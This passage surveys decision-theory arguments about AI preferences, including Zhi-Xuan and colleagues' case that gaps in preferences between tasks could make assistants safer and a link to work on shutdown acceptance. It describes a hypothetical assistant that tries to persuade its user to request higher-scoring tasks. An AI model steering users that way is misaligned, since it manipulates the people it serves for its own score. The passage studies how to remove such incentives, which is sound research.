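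*Rational choice* defines rationality without settling which outcomes are really better. Its definition requires that a chooser be prepared to pick, from the full list of possible outcomes, any outcome she might reach through a series of decisions. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and compares two options and then the winner with the third, she can end up with any of the three, depending on the order. She still meets the requirement in these cases if she would be prepared to pick any of them from the full list. The applicant who paid the dean $60 to end up with her original contract fails, unless she would have chosen that result from the full list. By this standard, a cycle is a fault only when it leads to an outcome the chooser would have rejected.

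### Utility as a standard for AI systems

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expected utility is the wrong standard for AI systems, even if some system could meet it. Meeting it tells us little, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a system that does nothing maximises a function that values doing nothing. To predict what a system will do, a researcher needs to narrow down which utility functions it might have, and the axioms don't do that.

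They also point to the amount of computation required. A utility function could depend on whether a road network has a tour of all its cities below a certain length, which can be extremely hard to check for a large network. In 2022, Camara showed that for a large class of utility functions, no practical method of choosing can satisfy the axioms and maximise the function exactly. An agent with limited computing power can maximise its own function approximately, or it can obey the axioms by following a simpler one, so a perfectly consistent model might be following a function that isn't really its own.

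Their most original argument is that gaps in an AI system's preferences could make it safer. Suppose a developer scores an assistant's work on each task and the assistant maximises its total score. A good piece of proofreading earns 9 points and a good tax return earns 4. The assistant then has an incentive to persuade its user to ask for proofreading, even though its goal changes with each request, because it compares scores across tasks.

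Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose removing the incentive by making preferences complete only within a fixed sequence of tasks. The assistant would prefer a good tax return to a poor one, but its preferences would have a gap between a day of tax returns and a day of proofreading. It would do each task well without trying to influence which task came next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build on Thornley's work on making AI systems accept being shut down. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into systems at scale, and they don't claim that a system with a single utility function must be unsafe.

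A forced-choice test would hide the assistant's gap between the two days, and a scoring method that penalised neutral answers would count the safety feature as a fault.

Expected utility theory also can't determine which preferences a system ought to have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see preferences as the product of reasons and values, and would judge an AI system by standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant.

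Ajayi and colleagues see more value in consistency. They argue that we can't trust an agent if its choices in one situation don't help us predict its choices in another, and that AI systems probably need coherent values to act safely in circumstances unlike their training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want steady preferences within each task, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. If a model favours A over B but B over an improved A within the same task, a gap between tasks can't justify those choices. The justification would have to be a gap between A and B themselves, which a researcher can test for.
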